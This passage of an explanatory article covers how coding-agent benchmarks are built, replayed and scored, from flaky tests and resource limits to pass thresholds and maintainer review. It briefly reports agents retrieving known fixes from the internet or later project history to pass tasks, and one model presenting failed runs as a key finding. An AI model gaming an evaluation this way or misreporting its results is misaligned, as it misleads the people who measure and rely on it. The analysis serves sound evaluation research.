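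Even at 83%, results varied widely between runs. Only 66 tasks (42%) passed in all 20 runs of the repaired version. The researchers then moved the benchmark to Harbor, a platform for running agents on benchmarks, adjusted the memory for each task and separated tests that interfered with each other. After they dropped one task and a few tests, the average reached 99.8%. On the old software, automatic retries raised the average from 88% to 94%, but they don't fix the underlying instability, and they also give wrong solutions a second chance to pass an unstable test.

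Designers should run the reference solution through the same software that handles an agent's work. SWE-bench installs each project in a folder called `/testbed`, but the OpenHands scaffold copied the files to `/workspace` and didn't reinstall the project there, so the tests ran the old code regardless of what the agent had changed. A designer who applied the reference patch directly in `/testbed` would not have noticed this problem.

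### When the reference has to be faster

Replays are harder to pass when the task is to speed up a program, because running times vary between runs and between processors. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, replayed the reference patches for 740 such tasks from three benchmarks. They used four types of Google Cloud machine, two with Intel processors and two with AMD, and ran three rounds on each, which makes 12 replays per patch. These are the numbers of tasks that survived all 12:

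| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks in the benchmark | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Reference patch gave a usable result | 98 | 138 | 498 |
| It was also faster than the original code | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| It also met the benchmark's own standard | 39 (38%) | 11 (8%) | 411 (83%) |

Each benchmark's standard is the rule its designers used to admit tasks. GSO generally requires every selected test to run at least 1.2 times as fast. SWE-Perf requires a statistically supported gain of more than 5%. SWE-fficiency requires the average time saved to be more than twice the standard deviation of the patched program's running time. Across the three benchmarks, 461 of the 740 tasks (62%) still met their benchmark's standard in every replay.

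SWE-Perf's timings varied less than those of GSO and SWE-fficiency, but its median reference patch cut the running time by only 0.03%, compared with more than 50% on the other two. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because SWE-Perf times the project's ordinary unit tests, which may barely use the code that the developer improved. The other benchmarks time workloads that someone chose or wrote to exercise that code.

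Passing all 12 replays is a demanding requirement. If the replays are independent, a task that meets its standard 95% of the time has only a 54% chance of doing so 12 times in a row (0.95¹²). For most of the GSO tasks that dropped out, the reference patch was faster in every replay, but not by enough. Those tasks are probably sound and need a longer workload or a lower threshold. The 90 SWE-Perf tasks whose reference patch wasn't reliably faster at all are a bigger problem, because an agent that matches the reference may have improved nothing.

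### The tests that ProgramBench threw away

ProgramBench publishes lists of tests that don't count towards the score. A critic noticed that one task's list had 79 tests, about a tenth of the task's total, marked "gold_fail", which apparently means that the original program failed them. The critic took this as a sign that the method of writing tests was bad and that the remaining tests might not show whether a program was correct.

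Yang and colleagues describe the same check as a filter that removes tests the original program doesn't pass every time. A test can fail this check because the agent that wrote it expected the wrong output, or because the output contains something that changes between runs, such as the time or a random number.

Yang and colleagues have the stronger argument. A discarded test can't lower an agent's score, and the check is meant to find bad tests. But the critic has reason to doubt the agent that wrote the tests. If a tenth of its tests for a program contradict that program, it has probably written other bad tests that this filter can't catch, such as ones that check too little or use a command nobody could know about. Discarding tests may also leave some behaviour untested.

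The filter seems to miss some unstable tests too. An adaptation of ProgramBench for Harbor includes an option to submit the original program as the answer. According to its notes, even the original should average below 100%, partly because of unstable tests. Such tests matter a great deal when one failure is enough to fail the task. Suppose a task has 770 tests, the median for ProgramBench, and each fails at random once in 10,000 runs. A perfect copy of the program would then fail the task about 7% of the time (1 − 0.9999⁷⁷⁰), and ten replays would miss the problem almost half the time.

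The notes don't give the average or identify the affected tasks. It would help to know how many of the 200 original programs pass every test in, say, 20 replays, because no agent can reliably solve the remaining tasks.

### Memory and time limits

Replaying the reference solution checks the computer that runs the tests. The agent also needs an environment to work in, and it usually needs more memory and time than the finished solution because it installs packages, tries things out and makes mistakes.

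The best measurements of how computing resources affect benchmark results come from Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026. Anthropic ran one Claude model with one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and varied only the computing resources. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. The strictest of the six settings shut down the agent's environment as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the loosest had no limit.

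Removing the resource limit raised the success rate by 6 percentage points, more than the gap between many adjacent entries on a leaderboard. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% of attempts, but this doesn't explain most of the gain. With three times the recommended resources, errors fell to 2.1% but the success rate didn't clearly change (p = 0.40). Most of the attempts that had been crashing would have failed anyway. Going from there to no limit reduced errors by another 1.6 points and raised the success rate by almost 4, so the extra resources were helping the agent solve tasks it otherwise couldn't.

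In the task bn-fit-modify, for example, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, which represents how several variables depend on each other. Some AI models start by installing Python's large data-science packages and, under a tight memory limit, run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others do the mathematics with Python's standard library and stay within the limit. Both approaches are reasonable, but which one passes depends on the memory limit.

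A tight resource limit can still be fair if the benchmark is meant to test efficiency and the agent is told about the limit. Otherwise, Anthropic advises setting two figures for each task, a guaranteed amount and a higher ceiling at which the system steps in. The two should be close enough that scores at either figure differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the recommended amount met that condition. Memory matters less on SWE-bench, where five times as much raised scores by only 1.54 points.

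Agents' results also vary from run to run in an unchanged environment. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that a score based on one run per task could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. A designer who tests two memory limits once each could easily mistake this variation for an effect of memory.

The effect of a time limit needs to be checked separately for each model. Only 34 ProgramBench runs reached the six-hour limit, but 29 of them were by Claude Opus 4.6, which attempted 200 tasks. The limit may well have lowered that model's score, even though it made no difference to most of the others.

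### The internet and missing files

An agent with open internet access can look up the answer instead of working it out. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, audited runs on SWE-bench Pro and found that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes. When Cursor restricted internet access and hid the project's later history, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

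The 63% amounts to about 55 points of Opus's original score, but the score fell by only 14 points under the restrictions, so Opus could evidently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer. The drop may even overstate how much Opus relied on looking up answers, because the restrictions could also have blocked legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading a library's documentation.

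Cutting off internet access can make a task impossible. Yang and colleagues left out programs that need a particular website, such as a Wikipedia reader and a chess client that finds opponents on lichess.org. They kept 18 networking tools, including web clients and port scanners, because an agent can start a server on its own machine and test the program against it.

Other effects of the ban are harder to spot. The median ProgramBench program relies on 10 other packages when it runs. The agent gets compilers and common programming languages but nothing installed for the particular task, so it may have to write code that the original developers simply imported. Documentation can also refer to web pages the agent can't open. One critic who opened the FFmpeg task reported that its documentation was a short file with little more than a note that the full manual was online. The agent can still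 read FFmpeg's built-in help, but a list of options is a poor substitute for the manual when a program handles so many audio and video formats.

Input files raise a similar problem. If a hidden test converts a spreadsheet, an agent without a spreadsheet to experiment with can't see what the original program does with one. ProgramBench uses a script to give the agent every input file from the tests except those in common text formats. The agent gets images, audio, spreadsheets and unusual formats such as HashiCorp's configuration files, but has to write its own PHP programs to try out the PHP interpreter. This rule seems sensible. It may provide more files than agents need, since some made their own test images with a few lines of Python, but an unnecessary file does much less harm than a missing one.

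A designer who can't get a task's environment to work can only leave the task out and say so. According to Epoch AI, infrastructure problems led OpenAI to run 477 of the 500 Verified tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini.

### Passing answers that nobody would find

A reference solution that passes every replay proves that a passing answer exists, but not that anyone could find it from the specification. The solution's author may have known things that the agent doesn't, or may have written the tests to fit the solution.

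The Verified task django-12308, which Aggarwal and Hu flagged as too strict, is an example. Django's administration pages displayed stored JSON data as a Python dictionary. The issue is a request to display valid JSON instead, and it includes a suggested fix, which is to call the field's `prepare_value` function. But one hidden test uses a dictionary that can't be stored as JSON and requires the page to display it in Python's format. An agent that follows the suggestion gets an error on that test. Aggarwal and Hu regraded 20 failed patches without this case, and all 20 passed.

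The reference solution for django-12308 would pass every time it was replayed, so replaying it would not reveal any of this. The same is true of pylint-4661, where the test rejects the folder named in the issue. ProgramBench's replays show even less about what an agent can find, because the reference solution is the original program. They show that the tests accept that program, but not that someone without its source code could write another one that passes.

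### Who has solved it?

The best evidence that an answer can be found is that someone has found it under the agent's conditions. When that is too expensive, designers turn to weaker evidence:

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The reference solution passes | A passing answer exists | Whether anyone could find it | A little computing time |
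| An engineer solves it alone | The specification and access are enough | Whether the agent's time limit is enough | All the working time the task takes |
| An engineer solves it with AI | The same, for a person with an assistant | Whether the AI remembered the answer | Some of that time, plus the AI |
| Any model solves it | The same, if it didn't look up or remember the answer | Whether weak tests let it through | Almost nothing if models are running anyway |
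| An argument from how the task was built | Nothing in the design rules out a solution | Whether the argument holds for this task | Almost nothing |

The most convincing evidence that a task can be solved is an engineer solving it with only what the agent gets. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't. The engineer who tried to rebuild MirrorCode programs by hand doesn't recall ever getting a perfect score, yet agents later solved more than half of the benchmark.

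Human attempts become impractical as tasks get longer. Yang and colleagues did not run a human study for ProgramBench, but they guess that an average task could take a person or team days, weeks or even months. At four weeks per task, one engineer would need about 15 years to attempt all 200 tasks once. Yang told Snorkel AI, "I can't implement FFmpeg from scratch in one month", and added that a model might. He sees ProgramBench as a test of work that people have done, but over far more time than the agent gets.

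A designer could instead try a random sample of tasks, but a small sample can miss broken ones. If 14% of a benchmark's tasks were impossible, a random sample of 20 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. Designers may also be tempted to sample the short tasks, but solving those is little evidence that the long ones can be solved.

Letting the engineer use AI makes longer tasks affordable and doesn't weaken the evidence much. The attempt tests whether the specification and access provide enough information to solve the task, and an assistant with the same restrictions adds only what it remembers from training. But if the engineer sees the hidden tests or the reference solution, the attempt shows only that someone who already knows the answer can reach it.

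Solutions by other models are the easiest evidence to get that a difficult benchmark's tasks can be solved, and they accumulate as people submit results. Chen and colleagues pooled ten public submissions on the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that remained after their replays. At least one submission was faster than the original code on 449 of the tasks, and at least one matched or beat the reference patch on 384. It is still unknown whether an agent can reach the reference's speed on the other 66.

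GPT-5.5's solution to cmatrix proves that no test in that task is impossible, but a model's pass still needs checking. According to *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1* (2026), most of the cmatrix tests check command-line options, and the few that cover the animation check only that something happened. A program with a poor animation might pass, so the result is weaker evidence that an agent can rebuild the program faithfully. It also doesn't show that seqtk or any other task can be solved, since each could have an impossible test.

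Arguments based on how a benchmark was built apply to all its tasks. For ProgramBench, the main one is that the agent can run the original program, but the agent still has to think of the right commands. Yang and colleagues add that any general-purpose programming language can reproduce what a program in another language does. This doesn't help much, because it guarantees only that a program exists, not that anyone can write it in six hours.

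METR (2025) made a different argument for tasks based on real pull requests. It reasoned that they require no private knowledge because the projects are well documented and their developers discuss everything in public, and its staff read every issue to check. This check is a strength of the approach and takes far less time than solving the issues. But public discussion helps an agent only if the agent can see it. For example, the developers settled the wording of the scikit-learn warning in a public pull request that the agent never gets.

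For a large benchmark, it makes sense to use the evidence that is easiest to get first and save people's time for the tasks that no model has solved. An engineer can start with the tests that every submission fails and check whether the required answer can be worked out from the specification. For pylint-4661, which none of the top 30 submissions solved, the engineer would compare the folder in the issue with the folder in the test. This takes a few minutes and doesn't require solving the task.

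## Turning test results into a score

The best attempts to rebuild gotree in MirrorCode passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case of editing dates. MirrorCode requires passing every test, so these attempts score zero, the same as an empty file. A benchmark that required passing 95% of the tests would count them as successes, and one that reported the share of tests passed would give them 99.95%.

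The pass mark noticeably affects MirrorCode's overall results. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the benchmark's paper as reporting at least one perfect attempt for 17 of the 25 programs. Lowering the pass mark to 99% adds four more, including gotree, and cuts the number of programs that no model has rebuilt from eight to four.

A model's score can depend heavily on how many tests an attempt must pass to count as a success. *MiniMax-M3 on DeepSWE* reports that the model MiniMax-M3 failed 94 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks, for a resolve rate of 17%. But 35 of the failed attempts passed at least 90% of the tests for the new behaviour. Counting those as successes would raise the rate to 48%, although some of those attempts may also have broken existing features.

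### Four ways to grade the same program

Take an invented compression tool with 770 tests, the median number in ProgramBench. Twenty core tests check that files survive compression and that the tool notices damaged ones. The other 750 check minor things such as help text and rare options. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* suggests giving a really important test a weight of 100 and a lightly used feature a weight of 1. With those weights, four flawed versions of the tool would score as follows:

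| What the program fails | Every test required | 95% required | Share passed | Weighted share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One minor test | Fail | Pass | 99.9% | 99.96% |
| One core test | Fail | Pass | 99.9% | 96.4% |
| 38 minor tests | Fail | Pass | 95.1% | 98.6% |
| All 20 core tests | Fail | Pass | 97.4% | 27.3% |

Yang and colleagues use the strictest rule for ProgramBench's main score because a single failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw. The second program in the table might restore damaged files without a warning, in which case nobody should trust it with their data. Designers also don't have to choose weights or a cutoff under this rule. But the rule treats this program and the one with a mistake in its help text as equally bad.

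Yang and colleagues also report how many programs pass at least 95% of their tests. This threshold allows for a few unfair or unstable tests, but it doesn't account for how serious each failure is. The number of failures allowed also grows with the size of the suite, from 11 of 224 tests in ProgramBench's smallest suite to 732 of 14,645 in its largest. In a suite with fewer than 20 tests, a program would have to pass every test to reach 95%.

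The share of tests passed shows progress even when every model's resolve rate is zero. Yang and colleagues consider it useful only for comparing models, because it doesn't reliably track how much of a program works. One reason is that a feature with 50 tests counts 50 times as much as a feature with one. A version of cmatrix, for example, could score well even if its animation is poor. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 similar tasks, tries to reduce this problem by removing tests that repeat each other.

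Scoring by the share of tests passed can also make very different models look alike. On MirrorCode, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 32%, but failed attempts typically pass at least 90% of the tests, according to The Decoder. If every failed attempt passed exactly 90%, the gap between the two models would shrink from 24 points to 2.4 under this scoring.

Weights can bring the score closer to what users care about. If wᵢ is the weight of test i, and xᵢ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the weighted share is

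Σwᵢxᵢ / Σwᵢ

The ordinary share of tests passed also reflects a choice about what matters, because it is the same formula with every weight set to 1. But somebody has to choose the weights, and ProgramBench has too many tests to weight one by one. Weighting whole commands or features would be more practical. Even then, a program with one fatal flaw can score 96.4%, as the table shows.

For tasks with hundreds of tests, a sensible compromise is to require all the core tests and 99% of the rest. This would pass the gotree attempts, assuming that editing dates isn't a core feature, and fail the tool that restores damaged files. Designers should decide which tests are core before they see any results, so that they don't favour a particular model, even by accident.

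### The chance of passing 770 tests

Suppose an agent's program passes each of n tests with probability p, and the results are independent. The chance that it passes all of them is pⁿ. For 770 tests, this gives:

| Chance of passing each test | Passes all 770 | Passes at least 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | Practically never | About 51% |
| 0.99 | 0.04% | Practically always |
| 0.999 | 46% | Practically always |
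| 0.9999 | 93% | Practically always |

When p rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the average share of tests passed rises by less than one percentage point, but the resolve rate goes from almost zero to 46%. Scores on a benchmark that requires passing every test can therefore stay flat for a long time and then jump. Under the 95% rule, the jump comes earlier, with the chance of passing rising from about 12% to 92% between p = 0.94 and p = 0.96. A commenter on *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* objects to thresholds for this reason and would prefer the full distribution of test results.

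Real test results are correlated because many tests rely on the same code. Suppose the 770 tests form 77 groups of ten, and the tests in a group always pass or fail together. If each group passes independently with probability 0.99, the program passes everything 46% of the time (0.99⁷⁷), compared with 0.04% if all 770 tests were independent. If all the tests depended on one piece of code, the figure would be 99%. The average share of tests passed is 99% in all three cases, but it varies more between attempts when tests fail together.

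Tests also differ in difficulty, which has the opposite effect. An agent that always passes 762 tests and always fails the other eight averages about 99% but never solves the task. The gotree results look more like this, since the best attempts apparently all failed the same test. Running the agent again might never fix that failure, however high its average is.

### Unfair tests and the ceiling on scores

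If one test in a suite of 770 is impossible, the highest possible pass rate is 99.87%. Under the 95% rule, that test uses up one of the 38 allowed failures. If the benchmark requires passing every test, nobody can solve the task.

A strict pass rule therefore needs much cleaner tests. If one test in 1,000 were impossible to pass, and these tests were scattered at random, only 46% of tasks with 770 tests would have none, by the same calculation as before, and no agent could score above 46%. The effect would probably be smaller in practice because unfair tests tend to cluster in the same task, as when several tests cover seqtk's `kfreq` command.

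If a share u of a benchmark's tasks is impossible, an agent that solves a share c of the remaining, fair tasks scores (1 − u)c. Suppose u is 15%, and two strong agents solve 95% and 90% of the fair tasks. They score 80.75% and 76.5%. The second agent fails twice as many of the fair tasks, but its overall failure rate is only about 1.2 times as high.

The impossible tasks shrink every gap between models by the same 15%, but they matter most among the top models, where the gaps are already small. They account for 78% of the first model's failures, compared with 26% for a model that solves half the fair tasks. These tasks may also be impossible only for a model that hasn't seen the answers. If the second model had memorized the solutions to a third of them in training, its score would rise five points to 81.5%, and it would overtake the better model. A five-point rise would rarely change the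 order of two models that were 20 points apart.

Models can pass some flawed tasks, so an estimated ceiling that assumes they can't will be too low. Human reviewers in OpenAI's audit judged 34.1% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks to be broken, yet the best pass rate had reached 80.3%. If the reviewers were right, models must have passed broken tasks making up at least 14.4% of the benchmark, even if they also solved every sound one. Weak tests can't explain all of those passes, because reviewers named them as the main problem in only 9.4% of tasks. Models must also have passed some tasks whose tests were too strict or whose descriptions were incomplete or misleading, perhaps by guessing well or remembering the project.

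A commenter on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, which would put the maximum score between 76% and 85%. The 80.3% score suggests that the 24% estimate is too high, unless the models passed some of those tasks from memory.

### Repeated runs

Agents often solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so designers also have to combine results across runs. The usual measure, pass@1, is the average share of tasks solved in a single attempt. With three attempts per task, pass@3 is the share of tasks solved at least once, and pass^3 is the share solved every time.

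Suppose one agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, while a second has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first also scores 50% on pass@3, which counts tasks solved at least once in three attempts, and on pass^3, which counts tasks solved all three times. The second has a pass@3 of 87.5% and a pass^3 of 12.5%. Someone who can check each attempt and try again might prefer the second agent, but someone who merges an agent's work without reading it needs the first, so pass^3 is the more useful measure for them.

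The choice of tie-breaker decided the order at the top of a leaderboard for senior-level software tasks that Snorkel AI (2026) published in July. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 33 successful tasks, but only 13 were common to all three. Snorkel AI broke the tie by pass@3, which put Fable 5 first and Sol third. Breaking it by cost would have put Sol first, because its output tokens cost an average of $0.99, compared with $2.98 for Fable 5. A user could run Sol three times for the price of one Fable 5 attempt, which would help if the user could tell which attempt had worked.

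### Error bars

An error bar shows how much a score might have differed by chance. For a single run on n separate tasks, the standard error of a score s is roughly √(s(1 − s)/n). Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists that model's ProgramBench score as 7%, with an error of 1.81 points, which matches the formula for 200 tasks.

Repeated runs provide less information than the same number of new tasks. Epoch AI's MirrorCode leaderboard uses 15 programs, two programming languages and three runs of each combination, for 90 attempts per model. If these were 90 independent results, a score of 50% would have a standard error of about 5 points. But if a model either always or never succeeds on a given program, there are only 15 independent results, and the standard error is about 13 points. Epoch AI's error bars show one standard error in each direction, so a 95% interval would be about twice as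 wide.

Easy tasks add little information about a model's ability. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* makes this point about METR's estimates of the length of task that AI models can complete half the time. METR used 228 tasks, but Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 98% of the 82 shortest, so those tasks barely help locate its limit. Impossible tasks are equally uninformative, so a benchmark can have far fewer useful tasks than its size suggests.

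Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports a score of 65.5% for Fable 5 and scores between 40.8% and 45.3% for the next four models, all with errors of just over 6 points. Fable 5's lead is clear, but the order of the other four could easily be chance. Comparing those four task by task might still separate them, because they all faced the same tasks and some of the chance variation cancels out.

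Error bars don't account for unfair tests, so more runs can make a wrong score look precise.

### Budgets and other conditions

A score also depends on how much the agent is allowed to spend. According to Epoch AI, many coding benchmarks limit each attempt to around $1–10, even for work that would take a person weeks. A low limit is reasonable if the benchmark is meant to show what an agent can do cheaply. But an agent that fails under that limit might have finished with more money, so the designer should state the limit next to the score.

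Reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before acting, is partly a budget too. Yang and colleagues used each vendor's default on ProgramBench, and vendors may choose those defaults with cost and speed in mind. In *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*, Lieret (2026) instead compared GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at the same named setting, "xhigh", and found GPT-5.5 significantly better on every measure. This is fairer in one way, but the two models may still do different amounts of reasoning at that setting.

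Sometimes it isn't clear which model earned the score. Claude Fable 5.1 refuses many tasks related to biology or hacking, so Vals AI let two older Claude models take over when it refused. On SRE Bench, they helped with 195 of 262 tasks. Vals AI published two scores for Fable 5.1, 22.90% with their help and 10.69% with those tasks counted as failures. The higher score may interest a customer who would use the same arrangement, but the lower one is a better measure of what Fable 5.1 does alone.

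### What to publish

No single rule suits every reader, so designers should publish enough for readers to apply their own:

- The result of every test in every attempt, with a fixed number for each test and the feature it checks.
- Any weights, and a list of discarded tests and tasks with the reasons.
- The tokens, cost, time, reasoning setting and scaffold version for each attempt.
- How the score treats crashes, timeouts, refusals, suspected cheating and help from other models.
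- The trajectories, which are full records of what the agent did.

Individual test results are the most important item to publish. A Stanford dataset of attempts at Yang and colleagues' benchmark includes the trajectories and the share of tests passed. Readers can use the shares to try a different pass mark, but to remove the `kfreq` tests or give them less weight, they need to know which tests each program failed. Designers can publish this without revealing the hidden tests by identifying each test only by a number and a broad feature name.

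Trajectories help readers decide whether a pass should count. Yang told Snorkel AI that the SWE-bench leaderboard began requiring them and that ProgramBench would do the same. On SWE-bench, some agents had found the fix by looking at later versions of a project, and many of the people submitting results hadn't noticed.

If the designer saves the agent's program after, say, one billion tokens and again after ten billion, readers can score both copies and compare the results without another expensive run. The earlier copy may understate what the agent could do with one billion tokens, because an agent told that this was its limit might have planned its work differently.

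## Grading by expert review

A score based on test results leaves out anything the tests don't measure. A maintainer reviewing a pull request also considers whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and comes with its own tests. Benchmarks can use the same kind of review, in which someone who knows the project decides whether they would accept the agent's work.

### Code that works but isn't ready to merge

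METR's August 2025 *Research Update* compared tests with review on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues without seeing the maintainers' tests.

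The agent passed the tests in 38% of its runs, with a margin of 19 points either way. METR's researchers then read 15 of its patches, one per issue, and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood. These are the shares of patches with each kind of problem:

| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
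| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, linting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as brittle or verbose code | 64% | 50% |

Apart from core functionality, the problems were about as common in the patches that passed as in those that failed. Four patches are too few to conclude much more.

One task was to write a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji made of several characters. The agent's version begins by checking the types of all three arguments, but the maintainer's version doesn't. The tests only supply text and whole numbers, so they give the same result with or without the checks. Someone who knows the project has to decide whether the checks are a sensible precaution or unnecessary code.

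METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make the four passing patches mergeable, about a third of the average time the maintainers took to do the tasks themselves. The agent had therefore done useful work that a yes-or-no verdict on merging doesn't measure. But the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers, and they couldn't know how many human patches would have met the same standard. METR also points out that both projects are stricter about documentation and testing than many software teams.

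### Maintainers on patches that pass SWE-bench

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) used real maintainers and added a control. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 agent patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, the most recent of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers worked in GitHub, much as they normally would, and didn't know whether a person or an agent had written each patch.

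As a control, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a 34% acceptance rate becomes an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the maintainers' scores were 24 points below the test scores with this adjustment and 35 points below without it. METR concludes that, with or without the adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

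The adjustment is the earlier correction for grading errors, with r = 0.32 and a = 0. It assumes that maintainers reject good agent patches as often as they rejected the human ones and never accept a bad patch. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, an acceptance rate of 34% would correspond to a true share of 41% rather than 50%.

The control is also small, at 47 patches, so the 95% interval around 68% runs from about 55% to 81%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The two reported gaps imply that the models averaged about 58% on the tests and 23% with the maintainers. The adjusted gap would then be about 16 points if the true baseline were 55%, and 30 points if it were 81%. A gap therefore very likely exists, but its size is uncertain.

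Some rejected patches broke other code or had bugs that the tests missed, and others worked but were badly written. A resolve rate would not have shown that GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than the Anthropic models, or that Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in quality.

METR checked whether the maintainers were just being strict about finishing touches by counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this lower standard, but the agents' scores under it were still only about half of their test scores.

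The comparison puts agents at an important disadvantage because they had a single attempt with no feedback, while most developers revise a pull request after a reviewer comments on it. METR says it isn't claiming agents are incapable of writing mergeable code, and it expects better prompting would fix many of the problems. It also found signs that maintainers' verdicts were improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference mostly disappeared when it counted only models that were the best available at release.

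### How FrontierCode turns a review into a score

METR's method needs new reviews for every new model. If a review takes 15 minutes, the 500 tasks in Verified would take 125 hours each time. FrontierCode avoids repeated reviews by having maintainers write their criteria in advance. Lu and colleagues report that the maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of the first version's 150 tasks. That is more than 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work, but software can then grade any number of agents using those criteria.

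Each task has blocking criteria, which a maintainer would insist on before merging, and non-blocking ones, such as readability. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria it meets. No solution can score more than 100%, so a model that averages 45.5% must have met every blocking criterion in at least 45.5% of its attempts.

The criteria use several kinds of check:

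- Hidden tests check behaviour, and ordinary build and style tools check that the code is clean.
- The agent's own tests have to fail on the original code.
- Limits on files and lines check that the agent hasn't changed more than it needed to.
- A language model reads the patch and judges qualities such as whether it follows the project's conventions.
- For open-ended tasks, a language model first edits the hidden tests to fit the agent's function names and error messages, and the edited tests then run as usual.

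The last of these would deal with pylint-4551, where the tests import a function whose name the agent couldn't know. But a model that edits tests can also remove a real requirement. This happened when Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen tests that were already fair.

The check on the agent's own tests is weaker for new features than for bug fixes. Any test that calls `rename_tag` fails on the original code because the function doesn't exist yet, even if the test checks nothing about the result. Running the agent's tests on a subtly wrong version of the function would be more informative.

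Before a task goes into the benchmark, its author tries to get a passing score with a wrong solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, to see whether the criteria reject it, and four solutions of different quality, to see whether their scores spread out. These checks cover both false acceptance and false rejection, which few benchmarks do. Lu and colleagues say that the result is 81% better than SWE-bench Pro, but they apply that figure to false acceptances in one place and to all grading errors in another.

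Version 2.0, released in October 2026, keeps this method. Cognition drew its tasks from 55% more repositories and included 43% more blocking criteria. One typical new criterion is that when the description mentions a bug in one part of the code, the agent should also find and fix the same bug in a similar part.

In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers found mistakes in the originals. One was a security vulnerability, which Cognition reported to the project. Knowing how many of the original changes pass the benchmark's criteria would give FrontierCode an equivalent of METR's 68%. Without that figure, nobody can tell how far the criteria are from what maintainers accept in practice.

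Claude Opus 5.5 led at release with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the highest score in its comparison.

Cognition sells a coding agent and trains its own models, so it has an interest in how these scores come out. *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) opens with that model's 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 at a much lower price. To its credit, Cognition also published the results on version 2.0, where SWE-2 scored 23.9% and fell from third to sixth among the eight models compared.

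The score of Kimi K3, the model that Cognition started from, fell by almost exactly as much as SWE-2's, from 44.2% to 17.7%. The scores therefore give no particular sign of favouritism or that Cognition tuned SWE-2 to the older version. Still, the tasks are private, so outsiders can't check them, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page about the previous version, is labelled "Not enough info".

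### Two models with the same benchmark results

Epoch AI has tried expert review on its own work, most of which isn't programming. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) examines whether models could take over tasks such as designing charts and planning research. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, and Epoch AI graded them by the standards it applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average.

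A score of 65% still meant failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of those pieces of work if a person had submitted them. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. A report with that mistake could meet most of a rubric's criteria and still be worthless, which is a good argument for some blocking criteria.

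In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported another round in November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

So the index did not show a difference that mattered to the people who would have used the work. The exact size of the gap deserves less weight, because on a set of 11 tasks, like October's, a 47-point difference on just four of them would produce all of it. Epoch AI also removes tasks that models can already do, which makes it more likely that no model will meet the standard on those that remain. For example, it dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try.

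### Is a reviewer fairer than a test?

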